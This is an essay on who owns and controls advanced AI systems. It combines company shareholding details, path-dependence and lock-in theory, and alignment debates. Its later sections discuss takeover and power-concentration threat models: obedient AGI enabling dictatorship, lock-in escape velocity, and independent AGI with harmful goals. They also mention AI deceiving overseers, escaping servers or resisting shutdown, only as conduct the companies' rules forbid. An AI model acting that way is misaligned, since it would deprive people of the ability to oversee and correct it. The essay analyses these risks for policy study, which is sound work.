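# Path dependence in the ownership and control of advanced AI systems

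## Who owns and who controls an advanced AI system

Advanced AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write, reason, program and carry out long tasks on request. Private companies build and run most of them, and design them largely to obey their operators, the people or organisations that run and instruct them. Who controls these systems in the future may be path dependent, meaning that it depends on the order of earlier events. Will private control last because companies developed the systems first, or could societies later move ownership to the public or share it more widely?

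Ownership here means legal title to a company or its assets, with the right to receive profits, vote and sell. Control means the practical ability to decide what developers train a system to do, who may use it and whether it runs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more generally as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that it is always relative to a particular party and level. For example, a customer may have full control over what Claude does with a spreadsheet but no say in Claude's next training run.

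### The parts that someone can own or control

A model is only one of several AI assets worth owning. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues for looking at the whole chain of chips, cloud services, data, models and distribution, because competing models may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

Chips and data centres are the physical part of that chain. Training and running a large model takes thousands of specialised processors, in buildings with heavy power and cooling. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft own many of the data centres and rent them out. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to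 its prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Chips can be shipped by air, but data centres can't be moved, and duplicating either takes a great deal of industry. Hardware is probably the easiest part for a state to seize, at least on its own territory, since officials can enter the building. They would still need electricity, spare parts and engineers to use it.

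A model is made up of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run it. The company that trained the model usually keeps them secret, often on rented servers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file that fits on an ordinary hard disk and is easy to move or copy. A state that seized one copy would therefore have to find and delete all the others to gain sole possession. This is practically impossible for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, once enough people have downloaded it. A contract can also give an outsider a claim on the technology. Microsoft has kept access to the technology of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, through 2032, according to *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025).

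Training methods, too, are partly files (code, data and records of experiments) that a company can copy or lose much as it can the weights. The rest is knowledge held by employees. Anthropic had about 5,300 of them in September 2026, according to its stock-market filing, as reported by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Nobody owns these employees, and they can resign or move to a rival. They can also threaten to leave, as most of OpenAI's employees did in November 2023 after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. A government can order a company to hand over its code, but it would find it much harder to make the researchers continue their work.

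Founders, employees and investors hold an AI company's shares and votes. They can sell their shares, and a legislature can force a transfer, usually with compensation. The company can also issue new shares, which reduces the percentage of the company owned by anyone who does not buy them. Shares normally carry votes, but a company's charter can separate the two, and several AI companies have done this.

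Companies also write rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its the Model Spec. Anyone can copy these public documents, but the rules affect a model only through its training and the instructions it receives when it runs. Whoever trains the model therefore has power over the rules. A state that wanted different rules would have to require them by law or take over the training.

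Most customers can use an AI system but do not possess a copy of it. They send requests to a server and get answers, and the provider can close an account in moments. Terms of service may determine what research a customer can do, how long the provider keeps data and when it suspends service. Marciniak calls this private governance, in which decisions are legally private but their effects may resemble those of public rules on access to infrastructure. The AI company often shares this power with a reseller. Cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to prospectus figures given by Lichtenberg. A customer cannot usefully seize access because there is nothing to take away, but a government can order a company to grant access or cut it off.

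### Ownership without control, and control without ownership

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, a stake worth about $161 billion at the price of Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026. All of these shares are non-voting. As a shareholder, Amazon gains if Anthropic prospers but has no formal say in what Anthropic trains, whom it serves or whether it turns a model off. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its US listing, these shares generally convert to voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer can gain votes that Amazon itself could not cast.

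Amazon also rents servers to Anthropic, which gives it some control over Claude. If it shut down the servers that run Claude in its data centres, those copies would stop, no matter who owned the weights. Contracts limit when a cloud provider may lawfully do this, but control here means practical ability. A provider seems more likely to limit Anthropic's computing capacity than to cut it off. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud providers may prioritise their own computing needs or those of other customers, including Anthropic's rivals in which they have invested. But a provider can stop only the copies on its own machines, and Anthropic also rents from Google and Microsoft, so it could restart Claude elsewhere to the extent that it found spare capacity.

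A regulator can stop the release of an AI system without owning or renting out any part of it. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about a month. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. These powers give regulators control over who may use a system, but only within their territory. The company keeps the weights, may keep running the model elsewhere, and still decides what to train next. If the prohibition covers only public release, the company can also keep using the model internally.

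Individuals, like the regulator, can have much power with little ownership. Altman took no shares in OpenAI when it restructured in 2025, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, but he remained its chief executive.

### A scale from private to public ownership

At the private end of the scale, private individuals and firms hold all of a company's shares and the profits and votes that go with them. A company listed on a stock exchange is still privately owned in this sense. It is called "public" because anyone may buy its shares.

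Ownership is shared when a body that acts for a wider group, such as a state, a public fund, a charity or an association of employees, holds part of the title alongside private investors. Shared ownership can be close to private, as when a public fund has 5% of the shares and no votes, or close to public, as when the fund has 49% and a veto over major decisions. Ownership is public when a state, a public agency or a group of states holds all of the company or project, or a majority of both its shares and its votes.

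The scale should be read separately for profits and for votes, because the same company can rank differently on each. Whether a charity counts as "the public" is also open to dispute. A foundation may have a duty to benefit humanity and still answer to no electorate, and counting only states and public funds as public would move several of the companies below towards the private end. Open weights are a separate matter, since a wholly private company can publish its weights and a wholly public laboratory can keep them secret.

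### The leading companies in late 2026

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That was roughly 7% of the shares then outstanding. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that up to a fifth of the offering was for retail investors, who could therefore have bought at most about 1.5% of the company in the sale.

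Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through their own company, a single special share with no right to profits. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so an outsider who bought every ordinary voting share would still be outvoted on those matters. By the counts in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the founders also own around 1.7 billion ordinary shares in total (some as options), or about 13% of the company.

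Their majority does not let them elect most of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed as a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. It is meant to help Anthropic balance profit against its stated aim of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees' independent power is less clear than the number of seats suggests. thezvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and the employees, who have a special class of votes, to overrule the trust if they act together. The founders' arrangement can also expire. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the founders' special share and the employees' special shares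 without payment.

OpenAI has no such founders' share. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the operating company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's description, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. The Foundation's control therefore does not depend on the size of its stake, which was 26% after the restructuring of October 2025 and which later share issues have probably reduced. In the restructuring it also received a warrant, described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, for many more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The stake and warrant together were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*.

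Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has fallen from about 27% after the restructuring to 24% in September 2026, as Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reported. Separately from its shares, Microsoft earns revenue from its contracts with OpenAI, which brought in $10 billion in the quarter to September, part of it for cloud services. The Japanese investment group SoftBank holds about 13% after investing $64.6 billion, according to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). OpenAI has not yet listed, but Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* describes its latest financing as a step towards a listing expected in 2027.

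| Company | Holder | Share of the company | Votes and special rights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | About 13%, counting some options | 50.1% of general votes through one special share, plus votes on their ordinary shares | Financial Express |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of seven directors | The Tech Portal |
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6% | No votes | Lichtenberg |
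| Anthropic | Google | 13.4% | No votes | Lichtenberg |
| Anthropic | Buyers in the November 2026 offering | About 7% | One vote per share | The Tech Portal |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 26% in October 2025, plus a warrant | Appoints and replaces all directors | OpenAI; Longterm Wiki |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | 24% in September 2026 | Ordinary stock; access to the technology through 2032 by contract | Infobae; Nolan |
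| OpenAI | SoftBank | About 13% in November 2026 | Ordinary stock | Sina |

On the scale above, OpenAI falls in the shared part if a charity counts as representing a wider group. Anthropic is closer to the private end because its trust has rights over the board but no claim to the profits.

Other frontier companies (those that train models at or near the highest current capability) belong to older businesses. Google's parent Alphabet and Facebook's parent Meta are publicly traded. Their founders have long held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, while outside investors own most of the companies' value. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, went public in June 2026, raising $85.7 billion.

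State-linked investors hold smaller stakes in the American companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company co-founded by the emirate's sovereign wealth fund, took part in OpenAI's autumn financing, as Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* reported. Singapore's state fund GIC has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, though GIC is not among the holders of 5% or more that Anthropic had to name.

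In China, the state's holdings often give it a closer role in running the business. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, took money in 2025 from investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou and Zhuhai. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, is also a large developer of AI models. In 2021 an entity owned by three state bodies bought 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which gave it the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. That 1% may well give its holder more influence over the business than Amazon's 14.6% gives Amazon as a shareholder in Anthropic.

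## Path dependence and lock-in, and how to tell them apart

More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8.5 inches apart. The engineer George Stephenson knew that gauge from an old coal tramway near Newcastle, and he used it again for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, who surveyed cases of path dependence in 2008, suggests that railways around the world might look different today if they had won.

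The standard gauge is therefore path dependent. Lock-in is path dependence so strong that, after some point, few of the earlier possible outcomes remain likely. Many path-dependent outcomes are not locked in. North America, for example, had six widely used gauges by the 1870s, largely because of who had happened to build where, but its railways soon agreed on one when long-distance traffic grew. Spain still has its own gauge, which is much closer to lock-in because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

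### Arthur's model

The best-known model of lock-in is in the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). People arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology also gains value r for every person who has already adopted it, perhaps because its makers learn from experience or because users benefit from sharing a system. Each newcomer takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it.

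In the numerical version that Puffert gives, a person who prefers B would get 10 from B and 8 from A if nobody had adopted either, so the preference gap is 2. The value of r is 0.1. After n_A people have chosen A and n_B have chosen B, this person compares:

- value of A = 8 + 0.1 × n_A
- value of B = 10 + 0.1 × n_B

For people who prefer B, A is worth more once 0.1 × (n_A − n_B) is greater than 2, so when A leads by more than 20 adopters. From then on, even they choose A, so its lead can only grow. B has a matching threshold. In general, the threshold is the preference gap divided by r (0.1 here), as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives.

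Before either technology crosses its threshold, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. With these numbers, a technology crosses its threshold after a little over 400 arrivals on average. One of them will almost certainly get there eventually, but nobody can know in advance which. A's chance of winning is 50% at the start, about 75% when it leads by 10, and 100% when it leads by more than 20. The outcome is therefore path dependent from the first arrival, because every choice changes the odds, but it is locked in only after one technology crosses its threshold.

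Suppose a government then wants to bring B back. To win over one newcomer who prefers B, it has to pay the difference between the two values, which is 0.1 × A's lead − 2. This is 8 at a lead of 100 and 18 at a lead of 200, and a smaller subsidy changes nobody's choice. If the government paid only the newcomers who prefer B, the other half would still choose A and the lead would hardly shrink. Paying every newcomer until a lead of 100 had fallen to 20 would cost about 480. Starting from a lead of 200, it would cost about 1,990, so waiting until the lead has doubled makes the reversal about four times as expensive. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which uses an earlier version of the model, warns that a large subsidy could also drive out the dominant technology and leave the market just as one-sided as before.

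Neither technology in this example is better for everyone. In another of Arthur's examples, everyone values A at 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and B at 4 plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter. With 90 earlier adopters, B would be worth 31 and A only 19. But the first person chooses A, because 10 is more than 4, and everyone afterwards does the same, so B never gets the 30 adopters it would need to catch up.

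### When the options are forms of ownership

Now let A be private ownership of AI companies and B public ownership. The same arithmetic might apply, since investors, lawyers and managers get more practice with private companies each time one succeeds. But several of Arthur's assumptions no longer hold.

In the 1983 paper, Arthur assumes that both technologies are open to all and that nobody manipulates the choice between them. But private owners can lobby to keep private ownership and may lose a great deal if it ends. Arthur's adopters also decide separately and permanently, whereas shares change hands every day and a parliament can change the ownership of a whole industry with one law. A reversal therefore does not have to happen one adopter at a time.

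The model also assumes that the person who chooses gets the benefit. Founders and investors choose how to own an AI company, but customers, workers and the general public feel many of the effects. Private ownership could therefore last even with r at zero, because the people who would gain from a change are not the ones deciding. It is also possible that r is positive at first and then shrinks. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if the gains from further adoption run out, and private and public AI projects might coexist in the same way. The model can't be used to determine how strongly private control of AI reinforces itself, which is an empirical question.

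### How existing owners hold on

In *A Theory of Path Dependence in Corporate Ownership and Governance*, Bebchuk and Roe (1999) gave owners a much larger role. They wanted to explain why company ownership differed so much between rich countries with similar economies. Most large American companies had many small shareholders, while 85% of the largest German companies had a shareholder with at least a quarter of the votes. They proposed that earlier ownership affects later ownership both directly (structure-driven path dependence) and through its influence on the law (rule-driven path dependence).

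Their main example of the direct effect is a founder who sold half of her company's 100 shares to the public when it made sense for one person to control the company. Conditions have since changed, and the company is now worth $100 with her in control but would be worth $110 if small shareholders owned all of it. Control brings her private benefits, such as prestige or the chance to divert some of the company's value to herself, so her half is worth $60 to her and the other half is worth $40. If she sold her shares to small investors, she would get $55. She keeps control because selling would lose her $5, even though the other shareholders would gain $15.

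The other shareholders could in theory pay her $10 to step aside, but each would benefit from the change even without contributing, so each has a reason to leave the payment to the rest. She could also try to buy their shares first at today's price of 80 cents each, but they would refuse to sell for less than the $1.10 they expect later. If the company would be worth more than $120 without her, she would sell, because her half would bring in more than $60. She would also sell if a law ended her private benefits, since she would then be choosing between $50 from keeping control and $55 from selling.

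The obstacle is larger when a controller has many votes and few shares, as the founders of some AI companies do. The founder's $60 consists of $20 in private benefits and half of the remaining $80. With only 10 of the 100 shares, she would have $28, made up of the same $20 in benefits and $8 from her shares. Unless a buyer paid extra for control, she would gain from selling only if the company would be worth more than $280 without her. If Anthropic's co-founders gave up control, they would lose any private benefits but receive only about an eighth of any rise in the company's value.

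An ownership structure can also last because earlier investments have made it efficient. A company with many small shareholders may have designed its board and its managers' pay to suit them, and accountants and takeover specialists may have learned to work with such companies. Changing the structure would waste some of this investment. The existing structure may therefore be the best one available, even if a country starting from nothing would choose another.

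The rule-driven effect works through politics. American managers have lobbied for laws that make hostile takeovers harder and that discourage banks from holding large blocks of shares. Such laws keep ownership dispersed, which keeps the managers powerful enough to defend the laws. Where controlling shareholders dominate, they have the money and connections to protect laws that make control profitable. Bebchuk and Roe do not expect global competition to end this path dependence entirely, because a company can survive with an ownership structure that costs it, say, 10% of its value.

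Bebchuk and Roe's theory compares kinds of private ownership, but a state is in a stronger position than a group of small shareholders. It can use taxes to compensate a controlling shareholder, and it can force her to sell. A founder's refusal to sell therefore matters less against a state, and the owners' influence on the law matters more, since their best defence is to stop the state from acting. Public ownership could become just as hard to change. Employee representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory boards of large German companies, and Bebchuk and Roe think labour leaders might resist losing those seats even if the law made them optional.

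### Is harmful lock-in rare?

In *Path Dependence*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) argue that lock-in seldom does harm that people could have avoided. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists but is as good as any other. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time. In the third, people had a feasible better option but did not take it. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two degrees are common. They count only the third as a market failure, and say that claims of it in private markets have no empirical support.

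Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a bad outcome gives someone a chance to profit by preventing it. In Arthur's example of the slow starter, a company that owned technology B could sell it below cost to the first 30 customers and raise the price later. Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the most famous alleged case, the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David had argued that typists were stuck with QWERTY although the Dvorak keyboard was much faster. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that this claim rested on dubious experiments, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2–6% at most. Puffert reports a higher estimate of about 10% but agrees that switching would probably cost more than it gained.

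Puffert's main reply is that people usually cannot foresee which option will turn out better, so lock-in may come before anyone knows enough to prevent it. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this second-degree path dependence and would not consider it a failure, but the outcome still depends on history and may be worse than the alternative. Puffert also points out that their degrees do not account for who wins and who loses. This is a serious gap for questions of ownership. If private and public ownership of AI produced the same total wealth, the persistence of either would count as harmless, even if one left most of the wealth with a few thousand shareholders.

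Britain's coal wagons are a harder case for Liebowitz and Margolis. Until the mid-20th century, British coal travelled in small, worn-out wagons, many of which belonged to the mines. The historian Peter Scott, whose work Puffert summarises, estimated that larger wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and the law required them either to carry the mines' wagons at set rates or to pay heavy compensation. Nobody replaced the wagons until the state had nationalised both the railways and the mines.

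Another historian, Va Nee Van Vleck, disputed Scott's account, arguing that small wagons suited customers who wanted small deliveries. Scott did not work out whether changing the law earlier would have been worth the cost, so the case may be only second-degree path dependence. Still, scattered private ownership, protected by law, outlasted the conditions that had made it sensible, until the state ended it.

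The argument from profit is also weaker for a move from private to public ownership than for a choice between technologies. A company can make money by promoting a better technology, but no company owns the idea of public ownership or could recover the cost of promoting it. Politicians and voters would have to promote it, and Liebowitz and Margolis themselves say that less is known about path dependence outside markets.

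### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines how long institutions could last if developers built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It defines a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if an extremely well-informed observer would be notably uncertain before that time about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and much less uncertain afterwards, whether or not the outcome is efficient.

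Something can therefore last without being locked in. If advanced AI needed so much capital that private companies would have ended up owning it in any plausible history, there was never much uncertainty about ownership to remove. Private ownership would persist because of the cost of AI, and the order of events would matter little.

Finnveden and colleagues contrast their definition with that of the philosopher Toby Ord, for whom lock-in means that key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Ord's definition requires a decision about whose abilities count. A founder with a majority of the votes can give up control whenever she likes, so her control is easy to change in one sense, even if she is certain never to give it up. Finnveden and colleagues would count her control as locked in because the alternatives have become so unlikely. They admit that their definition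 treats a rash decision the same as a careful one. Under it, private ownership could be locked in whether the public regularly reconsidered it and kept choosing it for good reasons or had lost any means of changing it.

The philosopher William MacAskill considers this the best definition of lock-in but would rather do without the term. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he objects that "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, when often the people in power could leave it but choose not to. He argues that defining it as a state that will probably last does not work well either, because a society could be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, in which no single state lasts, or an event could settle where a society ends up long before it gets there. Since nobody can say exactly how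 large a fall in uncertainty has to be to count as lock-in, he sees lock-in as just a large amount of predictable path dependence.

MacAskill's term "persistent path-dependence" covers effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how valuable the future is. This definition is far too strict for most questions about ownership. Private control of AI that lasted 50 years and then ended would not qualify, though it would matter enormously to people alive during those years. It is more useful to choose a period and estimate how likely other ownership arrangements are within it.

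### Lock-in escape velocity

A group could secure power for centuries in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make a further 20 years in power very likely, then use those 20 years to do the same for another 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues had earlier described how an institution could become more stable step by step, spreading the effort over time and waiting for better technology, which might include stored copies of AI systems that preserve the institution's goals.

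This works because the periods get longer. Suppose the first period lasts 10 years, each later one is twice as long as the last, and the leaders have a 95% chance of staying in power through each. They then have about a 60% chance of lasting ten periods, or more than 10,000 years. If every period lasted 10 years, they would have the same chance of lasting only a century. The argument therefore depends on whether leaders can keep reducing their annual risk of losing power, which past rulers have mostly failed to do. Forethought's essay gives reasons why AI could change this, such as AI police and soldiers that never rebel.

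A leading AI company could try something similar by spending the profits from one model on the next model and on lobbying. But unlike MacAskill's world government, a company is subject to a state that can tax it, break it up or buy it. To reach escape velocity, private owners would have to use each period of control to make the state less able or willing to intervene in the next.

### One firm, private ownership and a set of values

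Suppose that OpenAI is the leading AI company in 2046. Its position is path dependent if a different order of events, such as an earlier breakthrough at Google, could have put a rival in first place. It became locked in only if, at some earlier date, a well-informed observer would have given every rival a negligible chance of leading in 2046. Arthur's model suits this case best, because customers choose among competing products and may benefit from choosing the same one. Even if OpenAI's lead were locked in, its ownership might not be, since a state could buy all the shares and leave the company in first place.

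Suppose that the lead passes from OpenAI to Anthropic, then to Google, then to a company that doesn't exist yet, all of them privately owned. No firm's lead is locked in, but private ownership may be. Competition among private companies is therefore poor evidence that public ownership is still possible. Whether private ownership is locked in depends on the chance that shared or public ownership will replace it within the chosen period, and Bebchuk and Roe's account of owners and laws is most relevant to this question. Private legal ownership could even be locked in while private control was not, if governments left the shares alone but decided what companies could train and release.

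Values can outlast both firms and forms of ownership. For example, a state that nationalised an AI company could keep training its models under the company's old rules. Values can also change while ownership stays the same, since a private company could rewrite its rules every year. Forethought's essay gives the example of the US founders, whose liberal values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years. Finnveden and colleagues use the term "global value lock-in" for a much larger event, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller range than was possible before and are very unlikely to adopt values outside it.

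Either a company or a country could bring about value lock-in. MacAskill regards competition among companies, countries and ideologies as an important source of change, which could stop if one group became dominant. Public ownership could therefore make lock-in more likely if it put all the leading AI systems under a single government, and less likely if it gave many groups a say in how developers train those systems.

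## AI systems designed to serve their operator

Anyone who takes over an AI company will want its systems to follow new instructions. How developers trained those systems to treat their operators partly determines whether they will. A system that obeys whoever runs it is easy for a new owner to use, but it offers no protection against an owner who would misuse it.

### Direct and social alignment

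People call an AI system "aligned" if it pursues the goals they want it to, but people want different things. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) therefore distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Direct alignment, or operator alignment, means that a system's goals are consistent with its operator's, whatever the effects on anyone else. Social alignment means that its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

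In one example, a man called Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. The system succeeds but also makes users much more politically polarised, and Mark does nothing about this. The system is aligned with Mark, its operator, but not with society. If the polarisation had dismayed Mark, the system would also have been misaligned with him, because the goal he gave it would have been too narrow.

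Social alignment, as Korinek and Balwit define it, requires a system to weigh benefits and harms as society would, but not to avoid all harm to others. If a company's AI helps it win customers from a rival, for example, the rival may lose a great deal, but most societies allow such competition because it benefits consumers.

This is difficult because society often has no clear preference. Suppose that three voters rank forms of ownership for an AI company from best to worst. The first ranks them private, mixed, public; the second mixed, public, private; and the third public, private, mixed. Two of the three prefer private to mixed, two prefer mixed to public, and two prefer public to private, so majority voting produces no winner. Korinek and Balwit answer that a system should respect the rankings that people generally agree on, such as that saving lives is good. Nearly everyone agrees that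 an AI system should not help someone steal a company, but far fewer agree on whether a state should own one, so social alignment gives a system little guidance about who its owner should be.

If society had clear preferences and ran the system itself, operator alignment and social alignment would be the same. Public ownership might bring them closer, but a public agency can have goals of its own or misjudge what people want. Korinek and Balwit warn that even an operator who sincerely tries to carry out society's wishes becomes a dictator if he misjudges those wishes or if the wishes change. They consider this a significant risk where no democratic process can correct the operator. The same warning applies to a founder or a charity that controls an AI company on humanity's behalf.

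### Friederich's argument against obedient AI

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that AI systems which always try to do what their operators want would be dangerous even if they worked perfectly. His argument is about AGI and has four premises:

1. AGI would be far more capable than any human, which would make it a source of great power.
2. An AGI with operator alignment would do whatever its operators wanted, so this power would be theirs.
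3. Sooner or later, some operator would want to use it for catastrophic ends.
4. Other people and institutions could not reliably stop that operator.

He concludes that obedient AGI would almost certainly lead to a catastrophe in time, such as a permanent dictatorship or even human extinction.

How much power an operator gains depends on how many others have similar systems. Millions of people already give instructions to ChatGPT and Claude, and if everyone had an equally capable assistant, nobody would gain much power over anyone else. Friederich mainly worries about a monopoly or near-monopoly. He also doubts that a world with several rival operators would be stable, because an attack by AGI, unlike a nuclear attack, might be covert and deniable, which would make deterrence harder.

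In late 2026, several companies train models at or near the frontier, so none has a monopoly. But even with wide access to AI, customers have less power than developers, who can close accounts or keep their best models for internal use. The number of independent developers therefore matters more to Friederich's argument than the number of users.

The claim that misuse would happen sooner or later depends on the length of time involved. Well-meaning operators can become corrupt, or worse ones can replace them. If the risk of catastrophic misuse were 1% a year, the total risk over a century would be about 63%. But if the annual risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each year, the total would never reach 10%. Friederich's argument therefore holds only if the annual risk remains substantial, and better institutions might reduce it.

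Friederich does not expect institutions to be enough. Even if the law allowed only elected leaders to use an AGI's most powerful functions, and strictly limited what they could do with them, the system would still obey a leader who ignored those limits. He compares it to an army that puts loyalty to its leader above the rules for its use. Other people would have to stop the leader, but they might be too weak to do so without an AGI of their own.

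This seems too pessimistic about the near future. AI companies depend on chips, electricity and often rented servers, so courts, suppliers and governments can restrain them in several ways. These checks would be much weaker if one group controlled the AGI, the data centres and the police. Friederich's argument is therefore stronger against obedient AI controlled by a government than against obedient AI controlled by a company that a government can still regulate.

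Friederich's alternative is AGI that serves society over many generations without being loyal to any particular person. He compares it to universities and constitutional courts, which have their own rules and are supposed to resist political pressure. It could be publicly or privately owned, as electricity systems are, but it would resist attempts by individuals to take it over.

Someone would still have to choose its values, and if they chose badly, it could become the dictator that Korinek and Balwit warn about. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a related objection to giving models so much independence. It explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that the company does not want its models to pursue this goal autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging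 moral questions on a very broad scale. This is a good reason for models to defer to their users on most matters. But OpenAI already writes the rules that users cannot override, so deference to users does not remove its power.

An independent AGI might also have harmful goals. Friederich accepts that such an AGI may be one of the greatest dangers to humanity, and says that if it is a greater danger than obedient AGI, racing to build his alternative would be very risky. Even so, he sees a reason not to build obedient AGI first and make it independent later. Copies of the early systems might spread quickly, and their operators would have the power and the motive to keep them obedient. If he is right, operator alignment could lead to lock-in.

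### Whom Claude and ChatGPT obey

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to be helpful, but neither asks for complete obedience. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, describe the character and priorities that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses "operator" more narrowly than Korinek and Balwit do, to mean a business or person that builds a product with Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, explains that Anthropic's instructions take precedence over those of operators, which take precedence over those of users. An airline, for example, can tell Claude to discuss only travel, and a passenger cannot remove that restriction. But the airline cannot turn Claude against the passenger's basic interests.

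Claude may refuse instructions from any of them, including Anthropic. A few prohibitions are absolute, such as those on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties and on helping with the most extreme attempts to seize control of society. Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. People who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and ordinary employees, who could refuse. Anthropic worries that AI could make these people unnecessary, and wants Claude's refusal to provide a similar check. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether those involved gained it by fair means, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly.

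This is close to what Friederich wants, except that Claude should not resist Anthropic's oversight. It may object and decline to take part, but it should not deceive or sabotage its overseers, escape from their servers, or resist retraining or shutdown. Anthropic says its authority comes from current laws and norms, which make it responsible for Claude's training and oversight, rather than from any special wisdom. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, it should stop helping and become passive.

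Critics writing in Lawfare object that Anthropic keeps ultimate authority over Claude while borrowing the language of constitutions and the prestige of public law for a corporate product. Constitutions are usually hard to amend, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is too early to make Anthropic's equally hard to change, because it is still an early draft and circumstances will change quickly. His argument is reasonable, but while the document remains easy to change, its rule against helping Anthropic seize power depends on Anthropic's willingness to keep it. A future owner could remove the rule and train the next model without it.

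OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company reorganised the document around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent, which it regards as the foundation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users guide the model within both sets of limits. The model should interpret instructions by what people want and value instead of always following them literally. The update also adds guidance on supporting human oversight and correction.

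Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gave each instruction a level of authority. The highest level consisted of "root" rules, which mostly prohibited things such as contributing to catastrophic risks or breaking the law. Users and developers could not override these rules, and neither could OpenAI through a message to a running model.

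Under the same version, a model was not to pursue goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown, or act as an enforcer of laws or morality. It could therefore refuse to help a company break the law, but it was not to report the company on its own initiative. OpenAI also promised not to allow the use of its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life, but it did so in an overview meant mainly for human readers. Anthropic addresses its rule on illegitimate power to Claude and applies it to Anthropic's own requests, so this rule more directly addresses Friederich's worry about a developer that misuses its own system.

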